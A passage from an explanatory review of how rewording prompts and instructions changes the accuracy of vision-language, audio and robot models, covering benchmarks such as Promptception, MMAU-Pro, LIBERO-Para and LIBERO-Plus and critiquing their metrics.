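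To measure consistency, Shah and colleagues introduced a consensus score. Suppose a question has n wordings and the model answers r of them correctly. The score for sets of k wordings is the share of all such sets in which every answer is correct:

CS(k) = C(r, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the published figure is the average over all questions. With four wordings and three right answers, CS(1) is 3/4, CS(2) is 3/6, CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0. So CS(1) is average accuracy and CS(4) is worst-case accuracy, except that the researchers count any answer with partial credit as correct.

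MUTAN's CS(4) was 32.8%, and Pythia, a stronger model, scored 39.5%. MUTAN's score is low, but its average accuracy over the four wordings was only about 50%. If its answers had been independent, it would have got all four right on just 6% of questions, so it must have been consistently right on many questions and consistently wrong on many others.

Shah and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent through training. A model answered a question, generated a new question from the image and its own answer, and then had to answer the new question correctly too. For the BUTD model, this raised CS(4) from 34.5% to 42.6%, but accuracy on the paraphrases rose only from 51.2% to 52.6%. The training mostly concentrated correct answers on paraphrases of the same questions and added few new ones. It also needed a filter, because many of the generated questions were not valid paraphrases,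 and training on all of them lowered accuracy on the ordinary benchmark.

### Caption templates in CLIP

Wording can affect image classification even when nobody asks a question. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a crane", and choosing the closest match. It learned from images and text on the web, where captions are rarely a single word, so the bare label "crane" is an unusual input. It is also ambiguous, since it could mean either a bird or a machine.

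CLIP's developers got higher accuracy by putting each label into a caption template, and higher still by combining captions from many templates, such as "a blurry photo of a crane" and "a drawing of a crane". The model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the developers averaged the lists for each label. Each template shifts the numbers differently, so averaging cancels much of that variation and keeps what the captions share, which is mainly the label.

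### Sixty-one templates for the same questions

Later multimodal models write out answers to full questions, and their scores also depend on the prompt template. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 templates on ten models, keeping the questions, answer options and images fixed. Eight of the models were open, with 1 to 38 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old. The three multiple-choice benchmarks were MMStar (single images), MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) and MVBench (videos).

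Ismithdeen and colleagues report accuracy deviations of up to 15%, but most differences were much smaller. They sorted the templates into 15 categories, such as formatting or prompt length, and calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy within each category. The median of these standard deviations was 0.78 points. Chance contributed little, since three runs of the open models on MMStar had a standard deviation below 0.3 points.

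Even modest differences can change which model looks best. The researchers compared each model's score under the simplest template with its average over all templates, leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of scores. These are three of the results on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | Simplest template | Average over templates |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3% | 57.0% |
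| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o trails InternVL and Gemini by about 5 points under the simplest template, but averaged across templates it is level with InternVL and slightly ahead of Gemini. This may be partly because the templates differ in how much they let a model write. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to do worse when they could reply only with a letter and better when they had room to reason, while step-by-step reasoning did not help the open models. Marking errors are an unlikely explanation. When the researchers checked replies from GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B on MMStar by hand, the program's reading of the answer matched theirs in over 99% of cases.

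The spread over all 61 templates is a poor measure of sensitivity to paraphrase, because many differ in meaning. One includes an offer of a $100 tip for a correct answer, and another includes a claim that option A has a 25% chance of being right. In a third, the model is told to act as a careless student who overlooks details, which cut the two closed models' accuracy by about half relative to the simplest template. A model that follows instructions ought to do worse when told to be careless. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the closed models' greater sensitivity to following instructions more closely.

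### Repeats and variants in Humanity's First Exam

The strongest models of late 2026 still make occasional mistakes on simple questions about pictures. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues organise 544 prompts into 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

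To pass a family, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models passed an average of 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models tested, passing 92.4%.

If failures were independent, a model that succeeds on 97% of single attempts would pass only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), compared with 89% if it attempted each prompt once. The top models pass far more than 61%, so their failures must be concentrated in a few families. A 3% failure rate means an average of about half a wrong answer per family. If only 14% of families contain any wrong answers, those families average three or four each.

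Those clusters could come from the variants or from the repeats. Suppose a model always fails one particular prompt in each of 14% of families and never fails otherwise. All its unreliability then comes from differences between prompts. If it instead fails a quarter of its attempts at every prompt in those families, all its unreliability comes from variation between repeated attempts at the same prompt. In both cases, it succeeds on 96.5% of single attempts and passes about 86% of families, close to the published averages. The share of individual prompts that it answers correctly in all four attempts would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 96.5% in the first and about 90% in the second.

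These success rates also don't represent everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' scores.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 316 image prompts and 228 text prompts, which partly explains the high share of visual errors. Even allowing for that difference, the models failed image prompts about twice as often as text prompts. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual tasks than with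 text and symbols.

### Rewriting that raises scores

Paraphrase can raise scores as well as lower them. MMAU-Pro, a benchmark from Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025), in *MMAU-Pro*, has 5,305 questions about speech, music and other sounds, all written by human experts. The researchers had Qwen3-235B paraphrase every question, then had GPT-4o write a second version that differed from the first. They tested two small models on the results:

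| Model | Experts' wording | Qwen3-235B's paraphrase | GPT-4o's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-MM-Instruct | 37.5% | 40.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.4% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

The paraphrase gap is therefore negative, about −3 points for the first model and −5 for the second. Both models still depend on wording, because the recordings and correct answers stayed the same, and a model that responded only to a question's meaning would have scored the same on all three versions. The headline score would understate these models' success for users who write like GPT-4o, but it might be about right for users who write like the experts.

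Kumar and colleagues suggest that the rewritten questions contain stronger verbal cues, which let a model find the answer without listening closely. The questions may instead be clearer, as Romanou and colleagues suggested for paraphrased text questions, and so help models make better use of the recording. Replacing the recording with noise would help distinguish these explanations, because a gain that comes only from verbal cues should remain without the recording.

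The gains may also be smaller than they look. In the paper's main results, the same two models score 38.7% and 46.1% on the original questions, higher than in the rewording experiment. Compared with those scores, GPT-4o's paraphrases add only about 2.5 points for each model.

### Misreading the question or misperceiving the picture

A wrong answer does not always reveal its cause. Another prompt in Humanity's First Exam asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture "do not have steam rising from them". The correct answer is four. A model that gives another number may have missed a wisp of steam, or it may have overlooked "not" and counted the steaming mugs.

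One way to tell whether a wrong answer stems from the image or the wording is to keep the picture and reword the question, for example as "How many of the mugs at the front are steam-free?" If the model repeatedly fails on the original wording and repeatedly succeeds on the new one, it evidently processes the image well enough, and the original wording caused the failures. If it fails under every wording, a visual error is more likely but not certain, since the model might also be bad at counting.

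Another way is to keep the question but replace the picture with a written description. If the model then answers correctly, it understood the question and probably misperceived the picture. But the description must include the details needed to answer the question. On MMAU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 35.3% with written captions and transcripts of the recordings, while its audio version scored 52.5%. A general caption of a piece of music may not mention the instrument that the question is about, so missing information may explain some of GPT-4o's failures with captions.

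Spoken mathematics and science questions avoid that problem, because a written version can contain all the same words. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 31.9% of the spoken questions correctly, while the text model it is based on answered 36.2% of the written originals correctly. But with 94 questions, the difference is only four answers. Speech recognition errors could explain it, but Kumar and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Audio training may have damaged the model's mathematical reasoning, or the model may recognize the question correctly but fail to connect it with relevant knowledge.

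Removing the evidence altogether shows how much a model can get from the words alone. Kumar and colleagues replaced the recordings with random noise and tested four models, on questions where guessing gives 23.4%:

| Model | Noise | Real recording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-MM-Instruct | 34.9% | 38.7% | 3.8 points |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.2% | 51.7% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.3% | 46.1% | 14.8 points |
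| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.6% | 52.2% | 21.6 points |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the questions contain few verbal cues that a model can exploit. That conclusion fits the two Qwen models better than Audio Flamingo 3, which answers nearly half the questions correctly without any relevant audio. For Phi4-MM-Instruct, having GPT-4o reword the questions helped almost as much as providing the recording. The rewording added between 2.6 and 3.8 points, depending on which score for the original questions one uses, and the recording added 3.8.

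Rewording a question can also change which parts of an image a model uses. Shah and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph most influenced Pythia's answers to four wordings of the same question. Under some wordings, the model gave little weight to the relevant part of the image and answered incorrectly. An apparent failure of vision can therefore begin with the wording of the question.

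## Robots given reworded instructions

Instructions to robots are often only a few words long, with no answer options or project code to help when the model misunderstands a phrase. The largest test of rewording such instructions is LIBERO-Para, which Kim and colleagues built on the LIBERO-Goal suite. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same scene, with a stove, a cabinet, a rack, a plate, a bowl, a wine bottle and some cream cheese in the same places, so the robot must rely on the instruction to determine whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate.

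### Ten tasks and 4,092 paraphrases

LIBERO-Para rewords the object and the action in an instruction independently. It changes an object's name in three ways, by adding a descriptive word ("gas stove") or by using one of two kinds of synonym ("cooker" or "cooktop"). It changes the action in ten ways, which range from adding "carefully" to indirect requests such as "I need the stove turned on" and "Is the stove heating up?" Object and action changes can occur alone or together, which gives 3 + 10 + 3 × 10 = 43 types of paraphrase. Most types have close to 100 paraphrases.

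Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and checked the paraphrases. Fifteen people judged whether each paraphrase in a sample of 205 should lead to the same behaviour as the original instruction. A majority accepted 204 of them, and at least twelve people accepted 183. The judges disagreed mainly about hints and other indirect requests.

Each of seven models attempted every paraphrase five times, for about 143,000 attempts in all. Two of the models were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned only on LIBERO-Goal and the other on four LIBERO suites. Two others were versions of π0.5. For one of these, the researchers froze the part that processes images and language and trained only the part that produces movements.

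| Model | Canonical wording | All paraphrases | Object names kept | Objects renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Goal only) | 97.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (four suites) | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 66.2% | 29.1% |
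| π0.5 (movement part only) | 78.6% | 39.1% | 50.0% | 30.2% |

Success fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Six of the models are within 3 points of each other on the canonical wordings but spread over 30 points on the paraphrases. VLA-Adapter drops from second on the canonical wordings to second to last on the paraphrases. It is the smallest of the models, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the only one not trained on robot data before LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT has 7.5 billion parameters but does only slightly better than X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports severe drops in every model tested with the LIBERO-Para protocol.

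### Why renaming an object does the most damage

The Goal-only OpenVLA-OFT loses 8 points when the paraphrases keep the object names or only add a descriptive word, and 56 points when they replace a name with a synonym. The two groups of paraphrases contain a similar mix of action changes, so the difference comes from the names.

The list of tasks helps explain this. Six of the ten instructions begin with "put", and the main verbs of all ten are just "open", "push", "put" and "turn on". A model could ignore the verbs and still tell all ten tasks apart by the remaining words. For example, only one instruction mentions both the wine bottle and the rack, and only one mentions the stove and no other object. Without the object names, six of the instructions would be almost identical. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that each object on the table allows only a few actions. LIBERO-Goal also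 uses a single name for each object, so fine-tuning on it never showed the models that a stove can be called a "range".

The size of this effect therefore depends partly on the ten tasks. Replacing the verb could reduce task success much more in a kitchen where someone might want the stove turned on, turned off or wiped clean.

The importance of object names also explains why two studies report such different drops. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used paraphrases that preserve every object reference. On LIBERO-Goal, these lowered success by 10.4 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 7.2 for π0.5, while the drops in LIBERO-Para were 33.2 and 26.2 points. Among the LIBERO-Para paraphrases that keep the names, the drops were 7.9 and 9.1 points, close to what Li and colleagues found.

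Even when the paraphrases kept the names, the original OpenVLA, an older model, lost 36.8 points in the same test. On the LIBERO-Spatial suite, it lost 14.8 points when a paraphrase replaced words and 48.0 when it restructured the sentence. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases tested across the suites changed the task, although a language model had approved them. The drops were about the same size on the remaining paraphrases, so the faulty ones do not explain the drops.

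New names are not always so harmful either. Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, tested a robot model based on Cosmos3, a system trained to generate video as well as actions. The robot model's task success fell by only 3.9 to 4.7 points on unfamiliar English rewordings, although seven of the ten commands contained synonyms such as "hob" for "stove".

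About 52% of the paraphrases in LIBERO-Para rename an object. That share follows from giving each type about the same number of examples, and real users may rename objects much less often. If the other changes stay in the same proportions and a share x of requests rename an object, the table implies:

π0.5's success rate = 88.5% − 32.5 × x percentage points

With x = 0.1, π0.5 would succeed about 85% of the time, a drop of 12 points from the canonical wording instead of 26. The ranking can change too. The Goal-only OpenVLA-OFT trails π0.5 by 7 points on LIBERO-Para, but it would do slightly better than π0.5 if fewer than about 9% of requests renamed an object.

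### Choosing the wrong object or failing to finish

A robot that hears "turn on the range" might move towards the wrong object, or it might reach the stove and fumble the knob. To distinguish these failures, Kim and colleagues compared the path of the robot's gripper in each failed attempt with its path in successful ones:

1. For each model and task, they reduced every successful path to 50 positions in space and averaged them into a reference path.
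2. They measured how far each attempt was from the reference, using dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses time, so that a slow movement can match a fast one along the same route.
3. They took the largest distance among the successful attempts as the cutoff. Failures within it counted as errors in carrying out the right task, and failures beyond it as errors in identifying the task.

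Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were beyond the cutoff, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues conclude that in most failures the robot was doing the wrong task from the start.

The method does not quite establish that. It measures the distance over the whole path, without recording when the paths separated or which object the gripper approached. A robot that reaches the right bowl, misses it and then wanders until time runs out could also end up beyond the cutoff. The researchers tried other cutoffs, but all were stricter, which could only increase the share of failures counted as the wrong task.

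Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, recorded which object the robot approached. They tested GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model, on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks set in the same scene. The robot must pick up the bowl on the stove in one task and the bowl on the wooden cabinet in the other. They tried five synonyms each for "stove" and "wooden cabinet" and counted a bowl as approached if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of it.

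On the cabinet task, the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts with the original wording but in 67.6% of 250 attempts with synonyms such as "sideboard" and "bureau". In the 81 failures, it approached the correct bowl 54 times, neither bowl 27 times, and never the wrong one. With made-up words, it approached the correct bowl in 4 of 150 attempts. The robot was therefore responding to what the synonyms meant, but it often failed to complete the movement.

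On the stove task, success was 98% with the original wording and 90.0% with synonyms, and only "hotplate" caused a clear drop. These results show that a synonym can make a robot fail even when the robot has correctly worked out which object it refers to. They cover only two tasks and one model, so they don't show that Kim and colleagues misclassified most failures.

### The PRIDE score

Kim and colleagues also propose a score, called PRIDE, that gives more credit for succeeding on paraphrases that differ more from the original instruction. The distance between an instruction and its paraphrase is:

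PD = 1 − (α × S_K + (1 − α) × S_T)

S_K measures how similar the content words are. Software finds the word in the paraphrase most similar to each content word in the original, and S_K is the average of those similarities. S_T measures how similar the grammar is. Software counts the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, divides that by the total number of nodes in both trees, and subtracts the result from 1. The weight α is normally 0.5. A success scores PD, and a failure scores 0.

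Take "turn on the stove" and "turn on the range". The published word distance, 1 − S_K, is 0.34, and the grammatical distance, 1 − S_T, is 0.38. Therefore:

PD = 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.36

The grammatical distance is surprising, since the two sentences have the same structure. Each has four words, so a distance of 0.38 corresponds to three edits out of eight points. The parsing software may have misread one of the sentences. If the grammatical distance were zero, PD would be 0.17, less than half the published value.

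The published scores also aren't simple averages of these distances. PD averages between 0.03 and 0.42 for the different types of paraphrase, so even a robot that always succeeded would average well below 0.42. Yet the seven models score from 32.0 to 69.2. Kim and colleagues don't explain the conversion anywhere in the paper or its appendix. They most likely divided the total PD of the paraphrases on which a model succeeded by the total PD of all the paraphrases it was given, then multiplied by 100. PRIDE would then be a success rate in which distant paraphrases count for more.

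VLA-Adapter's PRIDE score is 22.0% lower than its ordinary success rate, while π0.5's is 8.4% lower, so VLA-Adapter's successes are more concentrated on easy paraphrases. But PRIDE ranks the seven models in the same order as their success rates do. It also reflects what users would experience less closely than the success rate does, because it gives "Is the range hot yet?" (PD 0.65) more than ten times the weight of "carefully turn on the stove" (PD 0.06), and people probably don't use such hints ten times as often.

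### Smaller drops on a harder benchmark

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, report a much smaller effect of rewording. Their benchmark has five cumulative levels of difficulty. The first four change the positions, arrangement and appearance of objects. Level 5 also rewords the instructions, using synonyms, shorter text, a different word order, the passive voice or extra description. Average success across five models fell by 3.3 points from Level 4 to Level 5.

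However, the models succeeded in only 11.5% of attempts at Level 4, so they had few successes left to lose. Three of them also appear in LIBERO-Para, and the share of successes they lost was similar in both tests:

| Model | LIBERO-Para, success before and after rewording | Share lost | LIBERO-X, success before and after rewording | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% → 64.7% | 34% | 6.4% → 4.2% | 34% |
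| π0.5 | 97.6% → 71.4% | 27% | 24.1% → 18.0% | 25% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% → 62.1% | 37% | 6.0% → 4.1% | 32% |

The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and paraphrases differ and the LIBERO-X percentages are small. Still, LIBERO-X gives no reason to think these models handle rewording better than LIBERO-Para suggests.

The hardest kind of rewording varied between models. Extra description cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 1.2%, but GR00T N1.5 still scored 12.5%, close to its Level 4 score of 13.3%. π0.5 did worst with shorter text, succeeding 14.6% of the time.

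### Searching for one-word changes

Watts and Cui looked for small edits that make a large difference, rather than averaging over many paraphrases. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and the earlier model π0 on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot experiments. π0 had already been fine-tuned on several phrasings of each task to make it less sensitive to wording.

A language model studied the results for many phrasings and proposed sets of instructions that differ by one edit. The researchers then ran each instruction 72 times on π0 or 50 times on π0.5. They compared success rates with a two-proportion z test:

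z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with the two wordings, p is their average, and n is the number of attempts with each. A difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 50 attempts each and success rates around 50%, a difference must be about 20 percentage points to be significant. For "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate", with success rates of 100% and 2%, z is 9.8.

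Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings on π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests. At the 5% level, about 21 pairs would be expected to differ significantly by chance even if wording never mattered. The number of chance results is probably lower, because they also required a difference of at least 18 percentage points, which rarely occurs by chance when both success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

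On tasks that were part of π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of this size, far more than chance would produce. On other tasks, only 5% did, slightly more than chance would produce. The language model had picked wordings that it predicted would give different results, so the 44% does not estimate how often a random one-word change matters.

Some edits had similar effects in both models. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. Other edits had opposite effects on different tasks. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, although a person would act the same way on either spelling. The most ordinary phrase was not always the best. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove"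 but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove".

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a smaller test in which a robot had to put an apple in a pan. Here too, π0.5 was sensitive to paraphrase and to how much detail the instruction gave.

### Requests written by people

Watts and Cui also collected requests from people, which none of the other robot studies described here did. They received 37 survey responses from acquaintances aged 11 to 85. Respondents watched a video of a robot completing each task, then wrote how they would ask an 8-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. They never saw the canonical instruction. The survey produced 363 different requests for 12 SIMPLER tasks, with spelling mistakes left in.

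| Wording | Number of wordings | π0's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 12 | 36.1% |
| Natural paraphrases by a language model | 186 | 26.0% |
| Deliberately convoluted paraphrases by a language model | 72 | 24.5% |
| Requests written by people | 363 | 23.0% |

The headline score would overstate success on the respondents' requests by 13.1 points, and more than a third of the successes disappear. Some respondents wrote identical requests, but counting the duplicates changed the success rates by less than a point.

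The canonical figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 sentences. The robot attempted each one 288 times, so each sentence's success rate is precise, but one sentence with an unusually high or low rate could move the average by several points. The people's requests may also have left out details, as short requests to coding agents do, so wording may not account for the whole 13-point difference. The researchers' acquaintances are not a random sample of people who would use such a robot.

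Robots succeeded slightly less often with people's requests than with the language model's natural paraphrases, and no more often than with paraphrases meant to be convoluted. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that machine-written paraphrases are unfairly hard.

On LIBERO, by contrast, natural paraphrases written by a language model did little harm. π0.5 succeeded on 93.6% of attempts at ten tasks it had been fine-tuned on, compared with 71.4% in LIBERO-Para. One reason may be that few of the natural paraphrases used the words that lower success most. Only about 9 of the 200 paraphrases in the full test, which also covered ten unfamiliar tasks, contained "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner". Another may be that the tasks came from several suites, including some in which a robot can often succeed without the instruction.

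All the success rates in this section come from simulation. Kim and colleagues note that real robots face different physics, images and sensor noise, and nobody has checked whether the same paraphrases cause the same drops on a physical arm.

### How much the best wording can achieve

If some phrasings fail, others may work better than the canonical one. To find them, Watts and Cui had a language model write 16 phrasings of each task and tested them in simulation. They then showed the language model the results and asked for more, continuing for three rounds. They reran the best phrasing, including on object layouts not used in the search. The gain over the canonical wording was just as large on the new layouts, so it did not come from picking a lucky result.

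The researchers had divided the 12 SIMPLER tasks into five whose object names all appear in π0's training instructions and seven with at least one unfamiliar name. Success was 21 points higher on the familiar group with the canonical wording, but only 3 points higher with the best wording found. Much of π0's apparent inability to do new tasks was therefore a failure to respond to particular instructions.

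The same search did not close the gap for π0.5:

| π0.5 on LIBERO | Canonical wording | Best wording found |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in fine-tuning | 97% | 99% |
| Other tasks | 52% | 66% |
| Difference | 45 points | 33 points |

Most of π0.5's difficulty with unfamiliar tasks remained after the search, although the search might have missed a better wording. The 14-point gain on those tasks shows that wording matters there, even though one-word changes rarely had a clear effect.

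A best-wording score estimates how well the robot could perform if every user request were reworded into the phrasing that works best. It does not predict how well the robot will perform for users, because they can't test 48 phrasings in a simulator before giving an instruction.

### Rewriting requests before the robot acts

Watts and Cui tried to build such a translator from simple rules. They gave Claude 5,453 phrasings, each with a score, and asked it to work out which kinds of wording the robot handled well. Some scores were success rates in simulation. For tasks without a simulation, they used the error in the robot's predicted gripper movement, which is only moderately correlated with success (r = 0.54).

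Claude condensed the results into sets of 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish" and changing "onto" to "on". A language model rewrites each new request once according to the rules, and the robot acts on the rewritten version. The robot model does not change. None of the 12 test tasks contributed to the rules.

On the requests written by people, the best type of rulebook raised success from 23.0% to about 28% or 29%, depending on which of three language models did the rewriting. That recovers 5 or 6 of the 13 percentage points lost from the canonical wording. Part of the gain comes from rewriting itself, since success rose to roughly 25% to 27% when the same models rewrote requests without the rules.

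Rewriting can also make a good instruction worse. Without the rules, it lowered average success on the 12 canonical instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, though this result again comes from very few sentences. Rewriting also delays the start of each task by about 4 to 20 seconds.

A separate set of rules raised π0.5's success on paraphrases of the LIBERO tasks it was fine-tuned on from 93.6% to 97.8%. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 points on the few requests that contained those words, and changing "dish" to "plate" raised it by 24. The rules made no measurable difference on tasks outside the fine-tuning set.

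## Robots that ignore the instruction

A robot that ignores the instruction has a paraphrase gap of zero, because rewording the instruction doesn't change its movements. For example, a robot might learn to put the alphabet soup in the basket whenever it sees a certain arrangement of groceries. It will pass every test that rewords the request for soup, but it will also put the soup in the basket when somebody asks for milk.

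A small drop in success under paraphrase can therefore mean either that the model understands many wordings or that it ignores the instruction. A changed-goal test distinguishes these two cases. The tester keeps the scene and starting positions the same, names a different goal that the robot could achieve in that scene, and records whether the robot achieves the new goal, the old one or neither.

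### Ten models on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters seven features of the LIBERO tasks, including the camera position, the lighting and the instruction. Language models reworded the instructions. Some versions of "push the plate to the front of the stove" are natural, such as "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". Others are close to riddles, including one in which the plate is "the flat surface used for holding food" and the stove is "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment".

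| Model | Original instructions | Reworded instructions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (trained on four suites) | 97.6% | 83.6% | 14.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 15.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 80.1% | 17.4 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 67.0% | 20.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no wrist camera) | 95.3% | 73.2% | 22.1 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 63.3% | 22.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 71.8% | 23.4 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 33.2 |
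| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 44.2% | 34.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 49.7 |

Task success falls by 25 points on average. Fei and colleagues call this minor because changing the camera view lowered the same models' success by about 62 points. They suspected that the models were not using the instructions much, so they ran two more tests to check.

In one test, researchers left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object, where each task is to put a particular grocery item in a basket, hardly changed. In a second test on the same suite, they changed both the instruction and the condition for success to another item in the scene, and success dropped nearly to zero. In the recorded examples, the robot still picked up the original item, such as the alphabet soup when the instruction said butter. The model's steady performance on reworded instructions in this suite can't come from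 understanding them, since it didn't respond to a plain request for a different item.

In Fei and colleagues' table, all ten models lost at least 14 points when the instructions were reworded. A model that ignored instructions everywhere would have lost nothing, so the table contradicts their broader conclusion that almost all the models ignore language.

### The same movements for "xxx"

Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests in LIBERO-PRO, using three paraphrases of each instruction. Across three models and four suites, average success with paraphrases stayed within 3 points of success with the original instructions, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that models cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions. The only apparent exception is a printed average of 90% for π0 on LIBERO-Object, but this is an arithmetic error, since the ten task results average 97%. The model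 listed as OpenVLA is probably OpenVLA-OFT, because it scores about 97% on the original tasks, while Fei and colleagues measured 76.5% for OpenVLA.

On tasks with a changed goal, average success was at most 2%. In another test, the original instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. The robot still did this when the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx" and other meaningless strings. When they kept the instruction but replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.

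A robot may fail at a changed goal because it ignored the instruction, or because it tried and failed, particularly if the new task needs a movement it never practised. To distinguish these cases, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, recorded which object the gripper touched and which task the robot completed. They wrote new instructions for LIBERO scenes, often naming objects that had only been in the background during training.

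| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the old target | Completed the named task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

So in most failures, the robot successfully performed the wrong task. Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from the scenes in one group of tasks. With the same instructions, π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could already do many of these tasks but had gone for the familiar target instead. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 14.4%, which suggests that it also lacked some of the skills.

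The problem also appears on a physical arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The arm then touched the left cup in 2 of the 10 attempts where the instruction named it, and the right cup in 3 of 10.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to calculate two movements at each moment, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them:

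Movement = movement without instruction + ω × (movement with instruction − movement without instruction)

With ω = 1.5 and a separate policy trained without instructions, π0.5 completed the named task in 21.7% of attempts, up from 13.2%, and the old task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. Most of the drop in old-task completions came from attempts that now failed at both tasks.

### When the scene gives the task away

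The large drops in LIBERO-Para all came from LIBERO-Goal, and the suites differ in how much a robot can work out about its task from the scene alone. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), LIBERO-Object has a separate scene for each of its ten tasks, the suite of long tasks has nine scenes for ten tasks, and LIBERO-Goal has one scene for all ten.

These counts limit how well a robot can do without instructions. In a scene with ten possible tasks, it can complete the wanted one about a tenth of the time, however skilled it is. If every task comes up equally often and doing one doesn't also complete another, then:

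Success without instructions ≤ success with instructions × (number of scenes / number of tasks)

If OpenVLA-OFT had to infer each task from the image alone, it could score at most about 98% on LIBERO-Object, 85% on the long tasks (94.5% × 9/10) and 10% on LIBERO-Goal. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions, it scored 98.2%, 85.0% and 10.0%. Removing the instructions apparently lowers its score only where the image doesn't show which task to do.

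LIBERO-Spatial is harder to classify. Its tasks share one scene with two identical bowls, but each task starts with a different arrangement, so a policy can often infer from the arrangement which bowl to move.

The table below compares OpenVLA-OFT's success under four kinds of instruction. The figures for original and missing instructions come from Fang and colleagues, and those for reworded instructions come from Fei and colleagues. The French figures come from *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026), which translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages.

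| Suite | Original | None | Reworded | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Long tasks | 94.5% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 84.4% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 80.5% | 64.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 53.2% | 15.2% |

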